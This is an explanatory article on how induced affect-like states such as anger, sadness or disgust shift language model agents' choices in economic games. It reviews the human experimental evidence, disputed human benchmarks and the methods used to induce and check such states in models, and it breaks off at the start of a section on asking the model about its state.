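# How affect-like states shape bargaining and cooperation among language model agents

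## What games do the agents play, and what is an affect-like state?

In a bargaining game with a single offer, a proposer has 10 dollars to divide and might offer the responder 2 of them. If the responder accepts, it gets 2 dollars and the proposer keeps 8. If it rejects the offer, neither gets anything. When a language model plays the responder, its instructions contain the rules, the offer and a request to answer with one word, ACCEPT or REJECT. *EAI* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, 2024) adds a sentence to instructions of this kind, telling the model that it is now angry and that this can affect its choice. The added sentence may change the model's answer even though the payoffs stay the same.

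Economists and psychologists have used games like this one for decades to measure how emotion changes what people do with money. Researchers now run the same games on language models after inducing a state that works like an emotion. They look for effects on bargaining, such as whether a model told it is angry refuses more offers, and on cooperation, such as whether it stops working with a partner who let it down.

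A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It becomes an agent when other software acts on its output. The software describes a situation, the model writes a choice, and the software carries out that choice and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In a repeated game, this text is usually the agent's only record of what the other player did.

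Agents of this sort have started to bargain with each other on people's behalf. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got a 100-dollar budget and a Claude agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents then haggled for a week in an office chat channel, without anyone approving their deals. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One seller's agent asked 75 dollars for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they settled on 65. Each side had made a concession, a move towards the other side's demand. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, expect agents to do more of this in negotiation and procurement.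 Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, note that smaller, cheaper models are also used to negotiate and allocate resources, often on a user's own device for speed, cost and privacy.

### The games and their payoffs

A real negotiation is hard to score because an observer doesn't know what the item was worth to either side. Laboratory games fix the payoffs, so researchers can work out what a player who cared only about their own payoff would do and compare that with what people do.

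The usual tool for the first part is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *s*ᵢ\* their equilibrium strategy and *s*₋ᵢ\* everyone else's, then *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) must hold for every player and every other strategy *s*ᵢ they could pick. Several of the games below interest economists because the equilibrium gives every player a lower payoff than some other outcome would.

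In the dictator game, the dictator chooses how much of 10 dollars to give the recipient, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator would keep all 10, but most people give some away. Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT*, take their human baseline from a review of many such experiments, in which dictators gave away 28.35% of the money on average.

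If the recipient can veto the split, the game becomes the ultimatum game of the opening example, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces to a 1982 experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, because 1 cent is better than nothing. A self-interested proposer who foresees this offers 1 cent and keeps $9.99. Human proposers usually offer 40 to 50%, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, and human responders commonly reject offers below about 20%. An offer of $2 out of $10 is therefore close to the point where people commonly reject, which makes it useful for testing whether a mood changes the decision.

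(The 1-cent split is not the only Nash equilibrium here. If the responder is set on refusing anything under 5 dollars, the proposer's best reply is to offer 5, and then neither gains by changing course alone. Economists normally discard that equilibrium because the threat is empty: faced with an actual offer of 2 dollars, a responder who cares only about money would take it. A responder who gets angry enough to refuse has a threat that is not empty.)

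Rejecting 2 dollars to deprive the proposer of 8 is retaliation, which means accepting a loss, or giving up a gain, to lower the payoff of someone who acted badly.

In the version of the trust game that *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes, the truster starts with 10 dollars and can send any part of it to the trustee, who receives three times that amount and may send some back. If the truster sends 5 dollars, the trustee receives 15 and might return 7, leaving the truster with 12 and the trustee with 8. Both do better than if the truster had sent nothing, which would leave them with 10 and 0. But a self-interested trustee returns nothing, and a self-interested truster who expects this sends nothing. People usually send something, often around half, and most trustees return some money, though frequently no more than the truster sent.

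The public goods game spreads the same problem over a group. Four players have 20 tokens each and decide in secret how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore ends with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 80 tokens to 128 and pays each player 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and pays each player 24, so the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 to its contributor, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. The multiplier varies between studies (Mozikov and colleagues double the pot in *EAI*), but individual and group interests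 still conflict as long as it is above 1 and below the number of players. People tend to start by contributing about half of their tokens and give less in later rounds. Many are conditional cooperators, who give roughly what they saw others give.

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. de Melo and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

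| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **You defect** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 7 instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it gives each player 3, while mutual cooperation would give each 5. (Textbooks write the four payoffs as T > R > P > S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff.) The instructions present the choice as an investment in project green or project blue so that the word "cooperate" doesn't influence the players.

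When the game is repeated, players can remember earlier moves and retaliate. Over the 20 rounds of this experiment, each player earns 100 points if both always cooperate and 60 if both always defect. Theory still predicts defection in every round. Both players defect in round 20 because no later round depends on what they do. Since cooperating in round 19 can't change that, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People often cooperate anyway, though they are more likely to defect near the end.

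The prediction changes if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that both players follow the rule *EAI* calls "vindictive", cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Cooperating earns 5 points a round, while defecting earns 7 points now and 3 in every later round. Cooperation holds if 5/(1 − *p*) ≥ 7 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ ½. So if the game has at least an even chance of continuing after each round, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep two entirely selfish players cooperating. Tit-for-tat is a more forgiving rule that copies the other player's last move, so it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does.

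Third-party punishment adds a bystander. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a dictator divides 30 points with a receiver while an observer, who has 10 points, watches. The observer can accept the split or pay a set price, from 0 to 9 points, to cut the dictator's earnings to zero. If the dictator keeps 20 points, gives 10, and the price is 3, an observer who punishes ends with 7 points and the dictator with none. An observer who accepts keeps 10 and the dictator keeps 20. The game is anonymous and played once, so the observer can't gain a reputation by punishing or benefit later from a change in the dictator's behavior. A self-interested observer never pays. Human observers do, more often as the split becomes more unfair and less often as the price rises. This is the cleanest test of retaliation among these games because the punisher has no loss to recover.

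A few other games turn up in the studies. In the battle of the sexes, two players earn 10 and 7 if they pick the same option and nothing if they don't, but they disagree about which option should be the one that pays them 10. It has two equilibria in which they match, and taking turns between them is the obvious fair solution. Lin and colleagues also use:

- the stag hunt, where cooperating pays best but only if the partner cooperates too;
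- an escalation game, where bidders keep raising so as not to lose what they have already committed;
- a sealed-bid auction;
- a "beauty contest", where players guess what the others will guess.

Payoffs and available moves also differ between studies. The prisoner's dilemma in *EAI* has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reduces the trust game to two yes-or-no moves, invest or not and return or keep. The order of the payoffs stays the same, but a yes-or-no version can't show whether an agent has become slightly less generous.

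### Where an emotion comes from, and who sees it

Anger at an offer of 2 dollars is an integral emotion, because the game caused it. If someone arrives at the laboratory angry about a parking ticket, that anger is an incidental emotion, because its cause is outside the game. The distinction matters because integral anger is a reaction to the proposer's offer, while the parking ticket has no bearing on whether 2 dollars is worth taking. In people, integral and incidental emotions can push choices in opposite directions.

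The distinction between incidental and integral emotion fits some of the prompts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* better than others. One prompt gives no cause for the emotion: "now you are angry, which can affect your choices". Another induces typical incidental anger by telling the model that a few minutes ago it discovered that a colleague, who is not its partner in the game, had plagiarised its ideas. In a third, the plagiarist is the partner, so the anger is directed at someone in the game, although the offence took place before the game and had nothing to do with the split. Liu and colleagues come closer to integral emotion. They name no emotion in advance, and ask the model to rate its state after it has seen the dictator's split.

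Displayed emotion is the emotion one player shows another, in words or facial expressions, whether or not it matches the player's own state. In the bike deal, the buyer's agent haggled as a weary, tearful cowboy down to his last hope because the employee it represented had asked for a cowboy. Mozikov and colleagues also separate display from state in their repeated games. They ask the model in one prompt what it feels after a round, and in another which emotion it wants its opponent to see. The meaning of a display depends on what has just happened in the game. When a scripted opponent in de Melo and colleagues' work smiles after both players cooperate, the smile suggests that it is content with the arrangement, but the same smile after it successfully betrays the other player suggests that it will try to do so again.

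Most studies pick emotions by name, usually anger, sadness, happiness, disgust and fear, from the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions. The alternative is to place a state on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Anger, for example, is unpleasant and agitated, while sadness is unpleasant but fairly calm. Liu and colleagues score both scales from −100 to +100, which avoids putting a word like "anger" into the model's text. The drawback is that anger and fear get similar scores, even though a frightened proposer and an angry one may make very different offers.

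### What "affect-like" means

An affect-like state is a condition of a model, produced by text or by the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), that shifts its behaviour as a named emotion might. If an experimenter creates the state before or during a game, it is called induced affect. Suppose a model accepts 2 dollars under plain instructions but rejects the same amount when the instructions include the sentence about anger. Calling its state affect-like means only that, in this respect, the model behaves as an angry person might.

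The term "affect-like" is cautious because a model's choice in a game cannot establish what caused it. Language models learn from text written by people, and in that text angry characters turn down insulting offers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, note that some internal representation of frustration helps a model predict a frustrated customer's next words. Such a representation could lead the model to reject an offer without feeling anything. Whether models have emotions in a fuller sense is disputed, and a record of accepted and rejected offers would look the same either way.

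Sofroniew and colleagues use a related term, "functional emotions", for "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans" under the influence of an emotion, and they too stress that it implies no subjective experience. Their term is narrower than "affect-like" because it applies only when internal representations of emotion concepts cause the behaviour, which researchers must look inside the model to establish. "Affect-like" also covers the many experiments in which researchers saw only the prompt and the reply.

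## How does emotion change bargaining and cooperation among people?

Calling a model's state affect-like compares the model with people, so the label depends on how good the evidence about people is. Experimenters broadly agree that low offers make people angry and that angry people are more likely to refuse them. They agree less about whether the anger causes the refusal, and even less about the effect of emotions unrelated to the offer.

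### Anger at a low offer

Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, proposed that responders with wounded pride see a small offer as unfair, get angry, and then give up money out of spite. In their large ultimatum experiment, responders rejected offers most often when they could judge how fair the offer was and hold the proposer responsible for it. Anger explained the rejections better than perceived unfairness did. Of two people who both consider 2 dollars out of 10 unfair, the angrier one is more likely to turn it down.

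This doesn't establish that the anger caused the rejection. Andrade and Ariely (2009), in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, point out that Pillutla and Murnighan measured anger but did not induce it, and called their own conclusions "correlational rather than causal". Ormos and Timotity (2023) add that a questionnaire about emotions may itself influence the answers, and that an analysis that includes anger but omits the emotions behind returning a kindness may overstate anger's effect.

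Researchers can also study emotion through physical measurements instead of questionnaires. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) reports brain scans of 19 people playing the responder. Each participant met ten supposed partners, then played 30 rounds over 10 dollars: ten with the partners, ten with a computer, and ten control rounds where they pressed a button for money. Everyone received the same scripted offers from the partners: five even splits, one offer of 3 dollars, two of 2 dollars and two of 1 dollar. The computer made the same ten offers. Participants accepted every even split, but they rejected offers of 2 dollars and 1 dollar significantly more often when they believed a person had made them than when a computer had. Since the amounts were the same, the difference must come from how people saw the proposer.

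Unfair offers from people also raised activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that responds to anger and disgust, and a $1 offer raised it more than a $2 offer. Participants with a stronger response there accepted fewer unfair offers (a correlation of −0.45 in the right insula). The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which usually helps people keep a goal in mind, also became more active, but its activity didn't predict who would reject. Sanfey and colleagues suggest that the two regions compete, with activity in the insula favoring rejection of the unfair offer and activity in the prefrontal cortex favoring taking the money.

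This is still a correlation in only 19 people, and it barely reaches significance on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction. The insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so activity there can't show that someone felt anger in particular. *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game* (2006) provides some independent support using skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. Conductance was higher for unfair offers and was associated with rejecting them, but both findings held only when the proposer was human.

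The impunity game tests whether responders reject unfair offers to hurt the proposer or just because they are angry. It works like the ultimatum game, except that a responder who rejects loses only their own share and the proposer keeps the rest. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30 to 40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70% in the standard game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. Retaliation can't explain these private rejections, because they take nothing from the proposer and send no message.

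*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. Rejections were lowest in the impunity game, even though people reported more anger there than in the standard game. People frowned at unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict who would reject them. On this account, people reject an offer that violates their code of behaviour when rejecting it affects the payoffs, and anger has little to do with the decision. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* uses anonymous versions of the game to argue that emotion alone can lead people to reject offers, but acknowledges that the question is controversial. Both sides find fewer rejections when the proposer's money is safe, so a good part of ordinary rejection depends on being able to take that money away.

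Responders may reject some offers to reprimand the proposer, since a standard ultimatum game gives them no other way to do it. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, let some responders do so without giving up their share of the money. They recruited 296 undergraduates to split 20 dollars in pairs, once and anonymously. In 62 pairs, the responder could only accept or reject. In the other 86, the responder could also write a note, which the proposer received with the decision. The proposer had already made the offer, so the note couldn't influence it.

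Responders who could not write notes rejected 12 of 20 offers of 4 dollars or less, while those who could rejected 6 of 19. Fifteen of those 19 wrote notes that independent readers classed as negative, and several accepted the offer but complained ("You are lucky I'm broke!"). The difference in rejections is large, but it comes from 39 decisions, and the one-tailed p-value of 0.04 would be about 0.08 in a two-tailed test.

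In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023) tested whether expressing emotions can replace punishment. In their first experiment, 203 people played one-round prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners whose moves came from a program. After each round, participants could pay 1 to 9 cents to take ten times as much from the partner. About half of them first told the partner how happy or unhappy and how calm or agitated they were, and this group punished defectors slightly less. In a second experiment, people who recorded their emotions privately punished defectors as much as people who recorded nothing, and they also cooperated less. Telling the offender about one's emotions therefore seems to replace punishment to a small degree, while expressing them privately doesn't.

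### A utility function for anger

The economists Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith have put the link between disappointment and spite into a formula. In the simplest version of their model, player *i* evaluates an outcome as

*u*ᵢ = *π*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ × *F*ᵢ × *π*ⱼ

Here *π*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and *π*ⱼ is the other player's. *F*ᵢ is frustration, the gap between what the player expected to earn and the most it can still earn, or zero if there is no gap. *θ*ᵢ is the player's sensitivity to anger. A player who isn't frustrated cares only about its own payoff, but a frustrated player also dislikes every dollar the other player gets, and this dislike grows with frustration.

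Suppose a responder expected 4 dollars out of 10 and gets an offer of 2. The most they can still earn is 2, so their frustration is 4 − 2 = 2. If they accept, the proposer keeps 8, and the responder's utility is 2 − *θ* × 2 × 8 = 2 − 16*θ*. If they reject, both payoffs are zero and so is the responder's utility. The responder therefore rejects when 2 − 16*θ* is below zero, that is, when *θ* exceeds 1/8.

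More generally, a responder who expected *e* and is offered *x* out of 10 rejects when *θ* > *x* / ((*e* − *x*)(10 − *x*)), as long as *x* is less than *e*. Some examples:

| Expected | Offered | Frustration | Rejects when *θ* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3/7, about 0.43 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/8, or 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1/27, about 0.04 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1/12, about 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | never rejects |

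An offer of 1 dollar is easier to refuse than an offer of 3 because the responder gives up less and is angrier. In the model, the response also depends on what the responder expected. An offer of 2 dollars is an insult to someone who expected 5 but acceptable to someone who expected 2, whereas a model in which people simply dislike inequality would predict the same response from both. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) analyse the ultimatum game in these terms, and in their analysis frustration leads to rejection only in responders who are sensitive enough to it. *Social preferences trump emotions* provides some support for the role of expectations, reporting that prosocial responders rejected unfair offers more often when they had expected fair ones.

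Anger of this kind can't explain every rejection. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps 8 dollars whatever the responder does. Under the formula, accepting gives the responder 2 − 16*θ* and rejecting gives 0 − 16*θ*, so the responder should accept at any level of anger. The 30 to 40% who refused must have had another motive. A free note to the proposer changes neither payoff, so it shouldn't change the decision unless writing it lowers *θ*.

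Bystanders are a problem too. In third-party punishment, the observer can keep all of its points, so its frustration is zero and it should never pay to punish. People do pay. In two experiments that manipulated anger and guilt separately, either emotion was enough to make bystanders punish, and punishment stayed low only when neither was present. So the simple model fits the victim of an unfair offer much better than it fits a witness. (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith also offer versions in which anger depends on whether the other player is to blame. Those fit better with Pillutla and Murnighan's finding about responsibility, and with the milder reaction to computers.)

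### Emotions from outside the game

In the simple anger model, frustration comes only from payoffs in the game. The model doesn't account for incidental emotions, such as sadness after a film, except perhaps as a change in *θ*. But most experiments with language models induce something like an incidental emotion, because the prompt names the emotion before the game starts. Human studies of incidental emotion are therefore the closest comparison, though their results are less consistent than those from studies of anger at an offer.

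Sadness has the clearest effect. Andrade and Ariely report that in Harlé and Sanfey's 2007 experiment, sadness unrelated to the offers made responders in the ultimatum game reject more unfair ones. The effect appeared again when 19 adults played the game in a brain scanner after watching short sad or neutral film clips.

A sad film gives people no reason to punish the proposer, so spite doesn't readily explain why they reject more unfair offers after watching one. An experiment that induced four emotions counts against the possibility that any unpleasant mood makes a bad offer look worse. Whether the emotion was pleasant made no overall difference to rejections. Disgust and serenity, in which people tend to withdraw, led to more rejections than anger and amusement, in which people tend to approach. Compared with a neutral group, the increase was significant for disgust and only marginal for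 serenity. People in the anger condition accepted offers about as often as the neutral group.

The null result for anger does not support the prediction that studies of language models rely on most, that angry people reject more offers. But Philippsen and colleagues cite several experiments in which induced anger increased punishment. The most likely explanation is that anger has a strong effect when its target is the person the player can punish, and a weaker and less reliable effect when it comes from a film.

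Andrade and Ariely tested whether an incidental emotion can keep influencing choices after it has faded. They showed 110 students either an angry or a happy video and then gave them an unfair ultimatum offer. After a neutral task to let the emotion wear off, the students switched roles and made offers in another ultimatum game and then in a dictator game. Angry people are usually less generous, but Andrade and Ariely predicted that students who had rejected the unfair offer while angry might conclude that they cared about fairness, and so later make fairer offers than students who had accepted it while happy.

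The dictator game was meant to separate two explanations for why the once-angry students offered more. They may have expected other people to reject low offers too, or they may have been trying to be consistent with their own earlier choice. Because the recipient in a dictator game can't reject an offer, the extra generosity should remain only under the second explanation. Andrade and Ariely report that the influence of the emotion outlasted the emotion. Their design had no neutral group, though, so we can't tell whether a difference between the angry and happy students came from anger raising rejections or happiness lowering them.

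Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), the usual reference on trust, induced incidental emotions in a series of experiments and found that happiness and gratitude increased trust while anger reduced it. The effects disappeared when people were aware of what had caused their emotion or already knew the other person well. Prompts to language models typically state the emotion outright, which exposes its cause. Dunn and Schweitzer measured trust mainly by asking people how far they would trust a particular person, rather than by having them send that person money in a trust game.

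The effect of happiness on cooperation among people is unsettled, and even its direction may depend on the game. In a public goods game, Drouvelis and Grosskopf (2016) found that people contributed less after being made angry than after being made happy. Andrade and Ariely describe a growing consensus that good moods make people cooperative, but other experiments suggest the opposite. Tan and Forgas (2010) titled their paper on the dictator game *When happiness makes us selfish, but sadness makes us fair*. Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen found that people in an induced good mood cooperated less in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than people in a neutral mood.

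### Punishment and guilt in groups

Experimenters can use the public goods game to test whether anger helps a group. Fehr and Gächter (2002) had 240 students play it in groups of four. In half of the rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone as punishment. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A punisher therefore couldn't profit if the free rider behaved better afterwards.

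Even so, 84% of the players punished at least once, and contributions were much higher in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it. To find out why players punished, Fehr and Gächter asked them to imagine a group where one member had contributed far less than everyone else. Nearly half rated their anger at that person as 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger is the immediate cause of the punishment. This is plausible, but the players were rating their anger at an imagined case, and the researchers did not vary anger independently.

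Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger leads players to punish free riders but also leads the punished players to retaliate, which makes cooperation more expensive to enforce. Punishment deterred free riding only when the punished players also felt social emotions such as guilt. Guilt made them less inclined to retaliate and more cooperative afterwards.

Ketelaar and Au (2003) induced guilt in people before a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which increased cooperation in later rounds among those who had started out uncooperatively. In a second experiment, people made ultimatum offers a week apart, and those who felt guilty about a selfish first offer tended to be more generous the second time. Guilt seems to act as a delayed penalty for behaving badly, even when nobody else has punished the person. Most studies of language models use a list of basic emotions that doesn't include guilt,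 so they mostly test emotions that start conflicts and omit one that helps end them.

### When the other side is angry

The effects so far come from a player's own emotion, but in a negotiation the other side's emotion also matters, because it carries information. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) had people play the seller of a consignment of mobile phones, negotiating price, warranty and service by computer with a buyer that was in fact a program. Between rounds, the sellers saw messages in which the buyer appeared angry, happy or neutral. They made larger concessions to an angry buyer than to a happy one. They took the anger to mean that the buyer was close to its limit, so they lowered their own demands to avoid ending without a deal.

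According to *The Social Power of Regret*, proposers in ultimatum games offer more to responders who show anger, probably because they want to avoid a rejection. So displayed anger works as a threat, but only if the proposer has a reason to fear rejection.

*A Social Functional Approach to Emotions in Bargaining* (Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) examined when anger fails to win concessions. When proposers knew more than their opponents about what the stakes were worth, they deceived angry opponents. When a rejection would cost them little, they offered angry opponents less. Anger wins concessions from someone who needs the deal and can't deceive the angry party. Otherwise it can cost the angry party money, because people would rather not reward anger.

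In a long game, people tend to respond much more to what the other player does than to the emotions it displays. De Melo and colleagues compare their models with people who played the same 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. They report partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For the human players, this was 0.183 for the partner's strategy, 0.016 for its reputation and 0.015 for its facial expressions. The faces had a small effect here, whereas the larger effects in the negotiation experiments come from a setting where people know much less about the opponent.

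### Two human benchmarks that disagree

To test whether a model reacts to emotion like a person, researchers need to turn these findings into a list of how each emotion is expected to change people's choices. Two such lists exist. Mozikov and colleagues put theirs in a row labelled "Human", where arrows show whether people give more or less under each emotion and whether responders accept more or less often. Lin and colleagues built theirs from a review of experiments with seven kinds of game. They use it to measure aligned drift, which is how far a model's choices move in the direction human choices would.

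For ultimatum responders, the lists agree about anger and sadness and appear to conflict about disgust and fear. The table restates both in terms of rejection:

| Emotion | Mozikov and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Human experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | more rejection | more rejection | yes for anger at the offer; mixed for anger from elsewhere |
| Sadness | more rejection | more rejection | more rejection |
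| Disgust | less rejection | apparently more | mostly more rejection |
| Fear | less rejection | apparently more | no clear evidence |

The original experiments on disgust mostly support Lin and colleagues. Moretti and di Pellegrino (2010) found that people induced to feel disgust rejected significantly more unfair offers than people in a sad or neutral mood. The experiment with four induced emotions is consistent with this result. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which also tests language models on this game, similarly summarises the literature as showing that sadness raises rejection and disgust can raise it further.

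Mozikov and colleagues also cite Moretti and di Pellegrino, but for the claim that disgust at an opponent reduces offers. That claim is about proposers, while the result above concerns responders. They add that disgust from an external source may even make people more generous, citing an experiment by Bonini and colleagues (2011) that used an unpleasant smell. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) lists that experiment among those where negative emotion made people *less* likely to accept low offers. The two descriptions can't both be right about the same responders. If Mozikov and colleagues are right, the smell experiment could be the source of their arrow, and the effect of disgust would depend on whether people can blame the feeling on something other than the offer. Since Moretti and di Pellegrino's result still stands, that would be a reason to split the disgust entry in two.

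Predictions about fear are hard to check because neither paper cites an experiment whose title mentions fear in a bargaining game. Lin and colleagues explain that where evidence was sparse or mixed, they used a prediction from appraisal-tendency theory. This theory holds that emotions carry over into how people judge new situations, so a frightened person sees the world as uncertain and outside their control, and avoids risk. That helps predict behavior in the trust game, where sending money is a gamble. It is much less helpful for an ultimatum responder, who chooses between a sure 2 dollars and a sure zero. Fear of a confrontation might make people accept, and a general bad mood might make them reject, so the effect of fear will be unknown until someone runs the experiment.

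The two lists also differ in how far a reader can trace them to their sources. Lin and colleagues describe their search, which they ran on 6 January 2026 through Google Scholar and other open sources, and warn about publication bias. They distinguish direct evidence, which comes from the game in question, from "mapped" evidence, which they carried over from a related task. For example, they map "anger increases punishment" to "anger increases rejection in the ultimatum game". But the final table marks both kinds of evidence with the same kind of arrow, so a well-tested effect and an educated guess count equally in a model's score.

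For their human comparison, Mozikov and colleagues cite four works. Judging by their titles, these are about fairness, giving in dictator games and the size of the stakes, not emotion. Elsewhere they cite emotion experiments, and some arrows match those: happiness lowers offers and sadness raises them, as in Tan and Forgas's title. Others are harder to trace to a source. The row shows anger raising the share that people offer, which goes against most of the literature. This may come from Andrade and Ariely's experiment, but there the fairer offers were supposed to come from students who had been angry earlier and no longer were.

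The row also lists happiness as making responders accept less often. But *Cognitive Models as Simulators* lists experiments in which positive emotion made people accept low offers more often. Mozikov and colleagues write that happiness raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in models as it does in people, but one of the two works they cite, by Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen, found the opposite. Lin and colleagues also expect happiness to raise cooperation in that game.

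If the benchmark's table gives the wrong direction for an emotion's effect on people, it can reverse the conclusion about whether a model behaves like them. All eleven models that Mozikov and colleagues tested in English accepted fewer offers under disgust. Their benchmark counts this as unlike people, but people in Moretti and di Pellegrino's experiment did the same. Reasonable human evidence supports the scores for sadness and for anger at a player who has just behaved badly. A score for fear in the ultimatum game mostly measures whether the model's behavior matches the guess of whoever filled in the table.

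## How is an affect-like state induced in a model and checked?

Researchers who want an angry language model have four options: tell the model that it is angry, give it an upsetting story, have it report its own state during the task, or change its activations while it runs. They usually want to show that something like anger changed the model's choice, but with each method the change could have other explanations.

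A manipulation check, a separate test of whether the induction produced the intended state, can rule some of these out. It is done before anyone looks at the choices. For people, a short questionnaire after the film is usually enough. For a model, it is less clear what to measure, because its activations, the story in its prompt and its answer to a question about feelings may indicate different states.

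### Instructions and imagined events

To test a direct instruction, researchers run the game many times with and without a sentence such as "you are angry" and compare the choices. If the choices differ reliably, the sentence caused the difference. This test is easy to repeat and works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

The comparison doesn't show how the sentence had its effect. The model may have entered a condition that affects everything it does next, or it may just have written what an angry character would do. Asking the model how it feels hardly helps, because the prompt already contains the answer.

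A prompt can describe an imagined event instead of naming the emotion. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted a procedure psychologists use on people. They ask the model to describe, in about 100 words, a scenario that would make it very angry, without using the word. They then set up a conversation in which a user asks "How are you feeling right now?", insert the story as the model's reply, and follow it with the rules of the game. In one story, a friend who has worked hard for months loses a job to someone who contributed nothing, while the whole team watches in silence. The friend has no part in the game, so the anger is incidental to it. Presenting the story as the model's own reply also makes the model less likely to object that it has no emotions.

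To check the stories, the researchers had six models rate them for valence and arousal, and the ratings roughly matched human ratings of the same emotions. Language models asked to sort the stories into anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness chose the intended emotion 96% of the time. Three human readers sorted 80 stories each and got 73, 76 and 79 right.

A model that does poorly on one check can do well on another. Gemma3-4B gave overlapping valence and arousal ratings to angry and sad stories, so the researchers left it out of the main experiment, but it had no mismatches when the task was to choose a label. GPT-oss-20b, which they kept, had the highest mismatch rate on that task, at 7.5%.

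All of these checks also measure the story. Raters are instructed to score the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion". A good score shows that the story reads as angry, but it does not show that the model is still in an angry state 30 rounds into a game.

### A passed check and unchanged choices

Ho and colleagues used the Iowa gambling task, where a player draws from four decks of cards over 100 rounds. Two decks pay 100 dollars a draw but carry penalties so large that the player loses money in the long run. The other two pay 50 dollars a draw, and the player gains money in the long run. The score is draws from the profitable decks minus draws from the losing ones. In the human study they followed, happy people improved sharply early on, while sad people improved more gradually.

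Ho and colleagues compared angry and neutral agents built from four models. Each model played in three designs: one that saw a list of past results, one that also reasoned before each choice, and one that wrote itself short notes on strategy. With four measures of performance, that made 48 comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, both for the same model in the same design. If anger had no effect, chance would produce about 2.4 such results (48 × 0.05).

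Anger could still have an effect, even a moderate one in the agents that kept notes. In those agents, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of three or four choices over a block of 20 rounds, compared with one or two in most of the simpler agents. Moving one choice from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by 2 points.

The researchers then looked for effects that depend on how the game is going. Among the note-keeping agents built on GPT-oss-20b, neutral agents that had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds tended to recover in the next 20, while angry agents were more likely to stay with the bad decks. Ho and colleagues conclude that anger made agents less sensitive to penalties. Qwen3-4B showed a weaker pattern that was not significant, and GPT-oss-20b was the only model where it was.

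Anger also changed how soon some agents settled on a deck. When given a list of past results, Qwen2.5-7B settled about 11 rounds earlier when angry, but GPT-oss-20b settled later in the same design. The researchers looked for these patterns after the averages showed no effect, and this one reverses between models, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on them.

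The study shows why a manipulation check can't replace measuring the effect on choices. The experiment depends on the story inducing a state and the state then affecting a choice, and the check tests at most the first step. If the researchers had stopped after their readers recognised 95% of the emotions, they might have assumed that angry agents gamble differently.

*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) reports an experiment that steered negotiating agents' activations to make them more empathetic. Buyers' use of thanks, apologies and indirect requests changed, but the rate of agreement and the improvement in price did not differ significantly from the unsteered agents'. A check on language alone would have passed without measuring the steering's effect on the deal.

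### Asking the model about its state

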